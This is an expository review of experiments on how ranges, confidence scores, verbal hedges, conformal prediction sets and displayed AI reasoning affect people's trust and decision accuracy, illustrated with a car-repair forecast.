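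Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while adding a sentence expressing doubt lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also lowered trust in the source of the number by 0.21, while the range barely changed it. People's opinions about immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

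In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, either alone, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range considered the figure more uncertain but trusted it about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with 10,519 people, in which ranges around COVID-19 statistics lowered trust in the numbers slightly at most and did not affect trust in their source.

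*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes studies of environmental risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The comparison between figures and sentences is slightly unfair to sentences, because people who read "somewhat higher or lower" weren't given the limits that a range provides. They had less information as well as different wording. A loss of trust also isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who learns that a figure is uncertain has good reason to rely on it less.

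Two other results matter more for chatbots. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" or "around" to a number, people did not see it as any more uncertain. Halving or doubling the width of the range also did not clearly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Few readers know whether 70,000 is a large error in an unemployment figure. A car owner has a better sense of the difference between 1 week and 11, so she may pay more attention to the width.

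### Why a wide range can seem less certain

A wide range can suggest either more certainty or less. A forecast that a repair will take 1 to 12 weeks is more likely to be right than a forecast of 1 to 3 weeks, because the wider range includes the narrower one. But a forecaster who knew very little would also give the wide range. "Certain" can therefore refer to the chance that the range contains the truth or to how much the forecaster seems to know.

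*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, reports five experiments on whether people see a wide or a narrow range as more certain. The 923 participants compared forecasts of the same quantity from two teams of climate scientists. One team might forecast warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. In the four experiments that offered a third option, such as rating the two forecasts as equal, 45% of responses treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one.

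Answers depended heavily on the question's wording. When asked which forecast "conveys more uncertainty", most people chose the wide range. When asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range, which was the right answer, and 25% chose the narrow one. Explaining that the range reflected variation between countries or parts of the world made no clear difference. In a sixth experiment, 105 students read an explanation of both ways of thinking and, on average, found it slightly more natural to associate wide ranges with uncertainty.

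Participants in one experiment also tended to think the team that gave the narrower range had more expertise. This gives developers an incentive to show narrower ranges, which are less likely to be right. Many readers would probably find "1.3 to 2.7 weeks" more certain than "1.1 to 11.5 weeks", and its source more expert, although the narrower range has only a 50% chance of being right.

Printing the probability beside the range should help readers judge how certain it is. Løhre and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Teigen and others in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow range with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving readers both a narrow and a wide range, though this makes the message more complicated.

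### "90% confident" or "right in 180 of 200 cases"

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of "likely", but readers may still wonder what it is a percentage of. "The AI is 90% confident" could describe a feeling, a calculation or a record of past results. A frequency such as "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" shows what was counted, and someone could check it.

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared two ways of stating an AI system's confidence in a study of 86 people. Participants imagined a retirement village that used an AI system to predict residents' risk of heart disease. They read a prediction with a short explanation, rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept it, and rated it again after seeing the AI's confidence. One group saw a percentage, another saw a percentage with the number of similar residents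 for whom the AI had been right, and a third saw both versions in turn.

When each group saw only one version, the form did not clearly affect whether people accepted the prediction. The size of the percentage mattered much more. In these two groups, a confidence of 90% raised the average rating by 0.50 points and a confidence of 65% lowered it by 0.25. Seeing the 60% may therefore make the owner less willing to accept "about 2 weeks", which would be reasonable if she had assumed the system was sure.

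When people saw the two versions side by side and were asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the frequency in 90 of 116 cases and the plain percentage in 10. But the frequency version always came second, and it gave more information because it included the percentage too. The researchers also invented the confidence figures. They measured acceptance and opinions, not whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the study doesn't show that frequencies improve judgement.

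In the group that saw only frequencies, a record of 200 similar residents raised acceptance and a record of 20 lowered it. This distinction is reasonable, because an AI system that has been right in 18 of 20 cases could plausibly have a long-run accuracy of about 70% to 97%, while 180 of 200 narrows that range to about 85% to 93%. But participants saw only four of the eight possible combinations of group size, confidence and predicted outcome, so the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the joint effect of the other two. The effect was also not clear in the group that saw both versions.

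### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots can also express doubt without a number or a probability word. In an early test of such hedges in a language model's answers, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could look up anything they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw personal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

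| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a personal hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Personal hedges such as "I'm not sure" clearly improved accuracy compared with no hedges, while the gain from impersonal ones such as "it's not clear" could have been due to chance. The 5-point difference between the two kinds could also have been due to chance, so this doesn't establish that personal hedges work better. The only clear difference between the two groups was that people who saw personal hedges were less willing to use the system in future.

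The accuracy gain probably came from people checking answers. In the group that saw personal hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges did not indicate which answers were right, but the AI system was wrong half the time, so almost any extra checking would help. With a more accurate system, random hedges would mostly lead people to check answers that were already right.

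Later experiments support the finding that hedging lowers acceptance, but other details of the wording also matter. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people judged an AI system's suggested moves on a board. Compared with generic advice, more descriptive advice reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and made people better at telling right moves from wrong ones, without making the AI seem less confident. Hedged advice made the AI seem much less confident and reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points more than descriptive advice did, though this reduction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

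Showing users uncertainty doesn't always make them check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty about individual words or word pieces, about relations within an answer, and about the whole answer. Showing it for individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied instead on the AI's own account of its uncertainty.

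### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

A hedge can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. Language models often have information that could make this possible. Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that three older models assigned to their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. The models' probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75–78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher estimate only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

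On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right far more often than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. The researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50–55% of the multiple-choice questions, and participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

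In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' internal confidence. People's estimates followed these words closely. Length alone also raised their estimates, without improving their judgement.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where it did, such as those where a participant read "I am not sure" and the model's own probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but it comes from a simulation. Participants never used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative, so the experiment can't show whether they would learn to trust the hedges or start to ignore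 them.

### Three wordings of the repair forecast

A chatbot could give the repair forecast in any of these ways:

- **One number:** "The repair should take about 5 weeks."
- **One range:** "There is a 95% chance that the repair will take between 1.1 and 11.5 weeks."
- **Two scenarios:** "There is a 60% chance that the workshop has the part, and then the repair should take 1 to 3 weeks. If the workshop has to order it (40%), expect 8 to 12 weeks. Ring them to find out."

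The evidence is clearly against giving a single number without a range. Adding "about" is unlikely to warn lay readers that the number is uncertain, since participants in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments did not notice the uncertainty in "estimated" or "around". In the Bank of England's study, half of the participants from the public thought a forecast without a range was fairly certain.

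The range would make the uncertainty visible, and the studies of official statistics suggest it would reduce trust in the system only slightly. But the ranges in those studies usually came with a central estimate, and trust fell more in the one experiment that left it out. Teigen's result supports stating the 95%, because otherwise many readers would take the range's width as a sign of ignorance. Researchers would still need to test how likely the owner thinks different values within the range are, since she may well assume that the middle is most likely.

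Adding more text to the range wouldn't necessarily correct that assumption. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared text, speech and charts as ways to present uncertain forecasts. Text and charts led to the most rational decisions, though people felt less confident about decisions based on text. One of the text forecasts gave the most likely overnight low, a range with a 50% chance and the full range, with a note that the extremes were less likely. For the repair, a similar note would steer the owner away from 10 weeks and towards 5, as a fan chart would.

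The two scenarios avoid this problem, and some evidence supports several of their parts. Percentages are less ambiguous than "probably" and "possibly", and most readers want them. Stating the cause also saves the owner from guessing why the system is unsure. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had hedged, most thought it had struggled with the question, but a few suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

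The message as a whole might not work, even though there is evidence for its parts. The owner might remember only the more likely scenario, as some people in Sarma and colleagues' experiment discounted a forecast that was far from the others. She might also treat 60% as a yes, or read the instruction to ring the workshop but not follow it. Researchers could test this by giving each wording to a separate group and asking how likely a 5-week repair is, how long they would hire a car for, and whether they would ring the workshop before booking.

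## Whether showing confidence and uncertainty improves decisions made with AI

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure four outcomes beyond whether people understand a display, and these don't always change together. If an AI system shows the car's owner "about 2 weeks, 60% confident", researchers can record whether she agrees with the forecast, whether her final answer is accurate, whether she rings the workshop to check, and how confident she is in her own answer.

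Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although they had become more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many might have done better by accepting its answers. Participants who started out more confident were less likely to adopt a conflicting AI answer, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence.

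### Why a good confidence score can leave accuracy unchanged

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions, each time choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Correct answers earned a bonus. Half the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people, and these scores closely matched the AI's real accuracy.

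Showing the AI's confidence scores changed people's reliance as intended. Participants who saw the scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. But final accuracy did not clearly improve.

The pattern of errors explains this result. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was high, most participants already agreed with it, so there were few answers to correct. When its confidence was low, the cases were also hard for people, and their own answers were no better than the AI's.

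A little arithmetic shows why this matters. On a yes-or-no question, if the user and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. Suppose that on cases of a given kind the AI is right with probability a and the user with probability h, and that their errors are independent. Then

P(AI right, given that they disagree) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

When the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right more than half the time if its confidence, a, is higher than the user's own chance of being right, h. If the AI's confidence is 60% and the user would be right 55% of the time, the AI is right in 55% of their disagreements, so she should accept its answer. If she would be right 80% of the time, the AI is right in 27% of them, and she should keep her own.

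Suppose the AI is 90% confident in half the cases and 60% confident in the other half, and is right that often, so that its overall accuracy is 75%. A user who is less accurate than the AI on both kinds of case can't beat 75% by using the score to choose between her answer and the AI's. A user who is right 80% of the time on both kinds can reach 85% by accepting the AI's more confident answers and replacing the others with her own. To beat the AI, a user therefore needs an informative score and some knowledge that the AI lacks. The owner has such knowledge if the workshop told her this morning that it has the part.

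A confidence score can still help a user who has no special knowledge if she would otherwise reject too much good advice, but it only brings her accuracy closer to the AI's.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI and telling those participants that it lacked this information. This made no clear difference to the results, perhaps because the AI's accuracy on ordinary test cases fell only from 84% to 83% without it. The experiment was also small, with 36 people seeing confidence scores and 36 not, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

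### A small gain from well-tested uncertainty

A larger study, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), did find a gain. It used the same census data, along with records of German borrowers and of students who had passed or failed a course. Each of the 445 participants judged 40 cases from one of the three datasets and learned the right answer after each case. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a chart of its uncertainty.

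People who saw the prediction with its uncertainty were more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, adding the uncertainty helped about a quarter as much as adding the prediction. Participants' confidence also tracked their accuracy better when they saw the uncertainty, and they took no longer to answer.

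Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than the AI on their own set of cases, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction, so showing the uncertainty probably helped mainly because people rejected good advice less often.

The conditions were also favourable because Marusich and colleagues already knew the right answers and checked the uncertainty estimates against them before showing anyone the estimates. A forecast for a new repair can't be checked this way, and the researchers acknowledge that a less accurate method might not help people.

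### Teaching users when to rely on themselves

A user who sees that an AI has low confidence still has to decide whether she can do better than the AI. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) tested whether teaching people about the strengths of humans and of the AI would help them decide. Showing uncertainty alone did not improve the joint performance of people and AI compared with plain recommendations. When participants also received the guidance on strengths, they became better at relying on themselves when they should, and joint performance improved somewhat. The difficulty and uncertainty of a case seemed to matter more than participants' skill with numbers.

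For the car, such guidance might be "the system has data on how long this job usually takes, but not on today's stock", which the owner couldn't learn from a percentage alone.

The source of an AI's uncertainty is similarly informative, but people may misinterpret it. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Telling them that the AI was uncertain made them rely on it less, and the effect was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's knowledge.

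If the aim is accuracy, one would expect the opposite, because a user may know a fact the model lacks but can't predict random variation better than a good model can.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

A chatbot's answer may contain several claims, some much less reliable than others, so a single confidence percentage can hide which ones are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. The researchers gave 192 US adults, most of them with degrees, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o mini. The answers were correct for four of the questions. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

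Everyone read the same answers, but the uncertainty display differed between four groups of 48. One group saw none. Another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
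|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was nearly 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was right half the time, the extra good and bad decisions cancelled out, as in the earlier example of a more polished display.

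Showing a confidence percentage for each step didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check its answers less. The estimated share of questions on which they clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. Participants in this group also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI's. Relying on the diagram instead of outside sources is risky because the same model produced both the answer and the uncertainty estimates.

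People who saw percentages for the whole answer or for its steps became less confident in their own answers, but none of the differences in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the methods for estimating confidence and the displays also varied. The researchers asked the model to state a percentage for the whole answer and for each step, then adjusted the step percentages with a further method. For words, they used the probabilities the model had computed while writing. Only the step diagram set out arguments for and against. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, which is reasonable for comparing products.

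The researchers also did not select answers for the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current models offer. Some participants noticed that the percentages didn't match how good the answers were. The questions were also hard. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers right.

### A set of possible answers in place of one

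An AI system can use conformal prediction to produce a list of plausible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. These lists contain the true answer at a chosen rate. For the car, the list might be "2 weeks or 10 weeks". A long list shows the user that the system is unsure, and a list with one item shows that it is fairly sure.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists with 450 people on three tasks. Participants named objects photographed from odd angles, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often.

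Conformal sets made people more accurate than three-answer lists or no help did on all three tasks. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but they didn't reliably make people faster. With slightly longer emotion sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

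This result may have a simpler explanation than people using the uncertainty information. The three-answer lists did not show which answer the AI ranked most likely, but a one-item conformal set did, so the gain may have come partly from seeing that answer. The experiment did not test this, because no group saw only the AI's top answer every time. On emotions and names, that answer was also more accurate than people were with any of the lists. It was right about 67% of the emotions. On photographs, people did better than the AI, but the AI made them less accurate on objects it recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

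Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included the missing comparison. They recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants either had no AI help or saw the AI's best answer with a confidence score, its ten best answers with scores, or a conformal set without scores. Twelve of the 16 photographs were heavily distorted, for example by blur or frost, which made the AI much less accurate. The researchers also chose a mix of easy and hard photographs, with shorter and longer sets.

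The results for four kinds of photograph show how much the best display depends on the case:

| Photographs | Average set length | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, undistorted, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, distorted, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, distorted, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

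On easy photographs, the AI's best answer was right and the other labels hindered people. On hard ones, the best answer was often wrong, and a list gave people a chance to recognize the right label. A confident wrong answer can also leave people worse off than having no AI help. On the hard, distorted photographs with shorter sets, people without help were right 24% of the time, compared with 17% for people who saw one answer. On the photographs with longer sets, people without help did as well as those who saw sets (52%) and better than those who saw one or ten answers.

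Across all 16 photographs, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. These averages depend on the researchers' mix of easy and hard photographs, so they don't show which display would do best in ordinary use. The conformal guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and the distortions violated that assumption. The sets for the selected hard photographs still contained the right label nine times in ten, but they might have missed it more often with another kind of distortion.

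Lists also reduced checking. Of the people who saw one answer, 60% described using the search tool to look for a better label, compared with less than 30% of those who saw ten answers or a set. A list seems to encourage people to pick from it, which works well when the list includes the right label and is short enough to read. When people with conformal sets mislabelled undistorted hard photographs, the set had included the right label 60% of the time.

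### Should users have to choose from the list?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. A strict version of the system only let participants choose from the AI's prediction set, while a more lenient version also let them choose "Other" and then any category. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI's best answer was right 84.8% of the time.

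The strict version gave higher accuracy at every list length worth using. People who could choose answers outside the list sometimes found a right answer that wasn't on it, but they more often failed to choose the right answer when it was listed.

A simple product shows what a designer has to balance. When users must choose from the list,

accuracy = P(truth is on the list) × P(user picks it, given that it is there)

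If a list contains the correct answer 95% of the time and users then pick it 85% of the time, their accuracy is about 81%. If a shorter list contains the correct answer only 90% of the time but users then pick it 92% of the time, their accuracy rises to about 83%. The best target may therefore be below 95%, and the only way to find it is to test the lists on people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did this by collecting answers for every list their system could produce, and they designed a method for finding a good length with fewer trials.

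Forcing users to choose from the list suits a task in which the AI is usually more accurate and the user has no outside information. It is harder to justify in the car example, where a mechanic may have just promised the owner her car in 3 days. If the list omits "3 days", a strict system would prevent her from entering it. The experiment tested members of the public on everyday images, so it doesn't show that doctors, for instance, would do better with less freedom.

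Even when a conformal set contains the true repair time, it doesn't show the owner how likely each time is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no well-defined best way to use a conformal set, whereas an idealized user can use calibrated probabilities to weigh her options. "2 weeks or 10 weeks" could mean a 40% chance of a long repair or a 10% chance. In the earlier hire-car example, a 40% chance justified a longer booking if a week without a car was more than one and a half times as bad as a wasted week of hire. At 10%, it would have to be more than nine times as bad. Adding calibrated probabilities to the list would solve this.

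### Numbers, colours and shading

In their second experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested different ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. The 600 participants answered yes-or-no questions and saw either a single estimate or a distribution, drawn as a needle on a scale or as a dotplot. Neither the added detail of a distribution nor the style of drawing made a clear difference to accuracy.

The format in which an AI shows its uncertainty may matter more when the AI is wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 study, 104 people answered customer emails using replies that an AI had ranked. Some saw the AI's uncertainty as decimal numbers and others as traffic lights. The two groups found the work about equally demanding, but their performance differed when the AI made errors. A test in which the AI is nearly always right could miss such a difference.

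Medical prognosis is harder to test, because doctors and patients may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) showed AI forecasts of Alzheimer's disease to 37 members of the public and 10 specialists. Continuous shading, which deepened or faded with the degree of uncertainty, made the forecasts seem more reliable and helped people recognize the model's limits. A simple mark for "uncertain" or "not uncertain" temporarily raised their confidence. These findings concern perception, and a forecast that seems more reliable doesn't necessarily lead to better care.

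### Decisions about an answer with two peaks

As reported, none of these experiments gave lay people an AI forecast with two separate peaks and measured their decisions. The distributions in Marusich and colleagues' second experiment come closest in form, but they showed the AI's uncertainty about a yes-or-no prediction, so participants had no reason to plan for a value between "yes" and "no".

Conformal sets can list two very different answers, and the evidence that short lists help on hard cases suggests that listing both outcomes may help with the repair forecast too. But an owner who sees "2 weeks or 10" may well book a hire car for 6 weeks, whereas nobody who sees "cat or truck" labels a picture as something halfway between them. Because the experiments on sets used categories, which have no midpoint, they can't show how often people make this mistake or which display prevents it.

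Researchers could score decisions by the size of the mistake, which is easy to calculate. Suppose a week without a car is three times as bad for the owner as a wasted week of hire. If she books for 5.2 weeks, the average of the forecast, she loses the equivalent of 7.7 wasted weeks on average. If she books for about 9.7 weeks, the best single booking, she loses 5.4. If she first rings the workshop to learn whether it has the part, then books the best length for that case, she loses 0.9.

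The phone call helps this owner about twice as much as moving from the worst of these bookings to the better one. An experiment on two-peaked forecasts would therefore have to record whether people call before they book. A display could leave them worse off if it helped them choose 9.7 weeks over 5.2 but made them less likely to call, as the step-by-step percentages made people less likely to search.

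## Whether showing the AI's reasoning improves judgement or only raises trust

The car's owner can learn from a confidence score how sure the system is, but not why. Many chatbots therefore also display reasoning, which comes in several forms. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. For the repair, it might be several hundred words covering last week's stock list, the possibility that someone has used the part since, and an estimate of 2 weeks. A reasoning summary shortens that text to a few sentences. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

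A model can also write a post-hoc explanation, which justifies an answer it already has. A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against the answer, such as "the list showed one part in stock, but the list is a week old". Any of these texts may not match the computation that produced the answer. The experiments below test whether reading them helps people judge the answer.

### Agreeing more often and judging better

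Like the more polished display in the earlier example, reasoning could make a user accept more answers without improving her judgement. To tell the two effects apart, let H be the share of right answers she accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. If the AI is right with probability r, her share of correct decisions is

accuracy = r × H + (1 − r) × (1 − F)

The difference H − F measures discrimination. It is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake.

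If an explanation raises both H and F by 10 percentage points, discrimination stays the same and accuracy changes by 10 × (2r − 1) points. Accuracy rises by 8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time and falls by 4 points if it is right 30% of the time. In many of these experiments the AI is wrong on half the questions, so the change is zero and any gain in accuracy has to come from better discrimination.

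### More agreement, even when the user knows more

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of showing an AI's reasoning in an experiment where 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates each. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI saw the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the right answer, and the researchers told them the AI couldn't see it.

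Participants learned the pattern from ten past hiring decisions. For each candidate, they answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and answered again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra information | Accuracy gained from extra information |
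|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than participants who had the same information, but less accurate than participants who also knew the personality rating. Agreeing with the AI more often therefore helped modestly for the first 20 candidates and did harm for the last 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning led people to rely less on what they knew.

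The size of the harm is less certain. The last column compares the second half of the experiment with the first, and the groups that saw reasoning did somewhat better in the first half, so they had less to gain. If extensive reasoning raised accuracy by 1 point in the first half, it lowered accuracy by about 2.2 points in the second, not 3.2. All three groups also used their extra knowledge, since participants in each agreed with the AI less often once they had the personality rating. Every line of reasoning ended in the AI's recommendation, so participants never read one that reached the opposite conclusion.

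### More trust without better answers

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, asked 559 people in the US to solve ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot on every problem and could ask it as much as they liked. The chatbot answered five of the ten problems correctly.

| What the chatbot showed | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Trust (1–5) |
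|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer with a summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is the most reliable, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by about 0.2 points but did not raise scores. The 95% confidence interval for a summary's effect on scores runs from a loss of about 0.4 problems to a gain of about 0.2, so a large benefit on this kind of task is unlikely.

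People who saw full traces solved 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI doesn't show GPT-5's full traces, so the full-trace group used a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models were equally accurate on these ten problems but may have written in different styles. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer after the trace finished.

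Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button gave people a chance to think for themselves, so traces may do more harm than the study measured. Another possibility is that some people took an answer from a confusing trace without pressing the button. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show people traces and summaries from the same model, with and without the button.

The researchers offered participants a bonus for correctly guessing their own scores rather than for solving problems. This may also have affected the results, because participants had little financial reason to check the AI's answers. None of the formats made people noticeably better at knowing which of their answers were right. In every group, the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was between 56% and 59%, compared with 50%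 for guessing.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast.

The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, who were meant to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw the AI's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right.

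One group saw only the answer, and each of the others saw it with a full reasoning trace, a summary, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided explanation. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, and other models wrote the summaries and explanations.

The paper gives H for each group, along with precision, P, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

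F = H × (1 − P) / P

For full traces, H is 76.0% and P is 57.9%, so F is about 55%, and people rejected about 45% of the wrong answers. The table also includes d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists often use to measure how well people tell two things apart, here right and wrong answers. It equals z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Unlike H − F, it doesn't automatically shrink when people accept almost everything.

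| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | H − F | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 7.6 points | 0.19 | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.9% | 12.5 points | 0.32 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 41.7% | 16.7 points | 0.46 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 20.8 points | 0.54 | 60.4% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 20.8 points | 0.58 | 60.4% |

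People who read full traces judged answers as accurately as people who read two-sided explanations. The percentages are consistent with 116 correct judgements out of 192 in each group. Trace readers accepted eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones, so they were more willing to accept an answer but no better at telling right from wrong.

Seeing a trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points compared with seeing the answer alone, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 2, so traces also don't appear to have made people accept answers regardless of quality. A second table in the paper gives slightly different percentages, probably because it includes a few more participants, but it also shows that people told right answers from wrong ones equally well with traces and with two-sided explanations.

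The sample is too small to support either account. Traces and two-sided explanations each raised accuracy by 6.6 points over the answer alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 17. That interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if each person's eight judgements came from eight different people. Researchers would need at least 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. The experiment can't show that any of these texts is better than the answer alone, or which of them is best.

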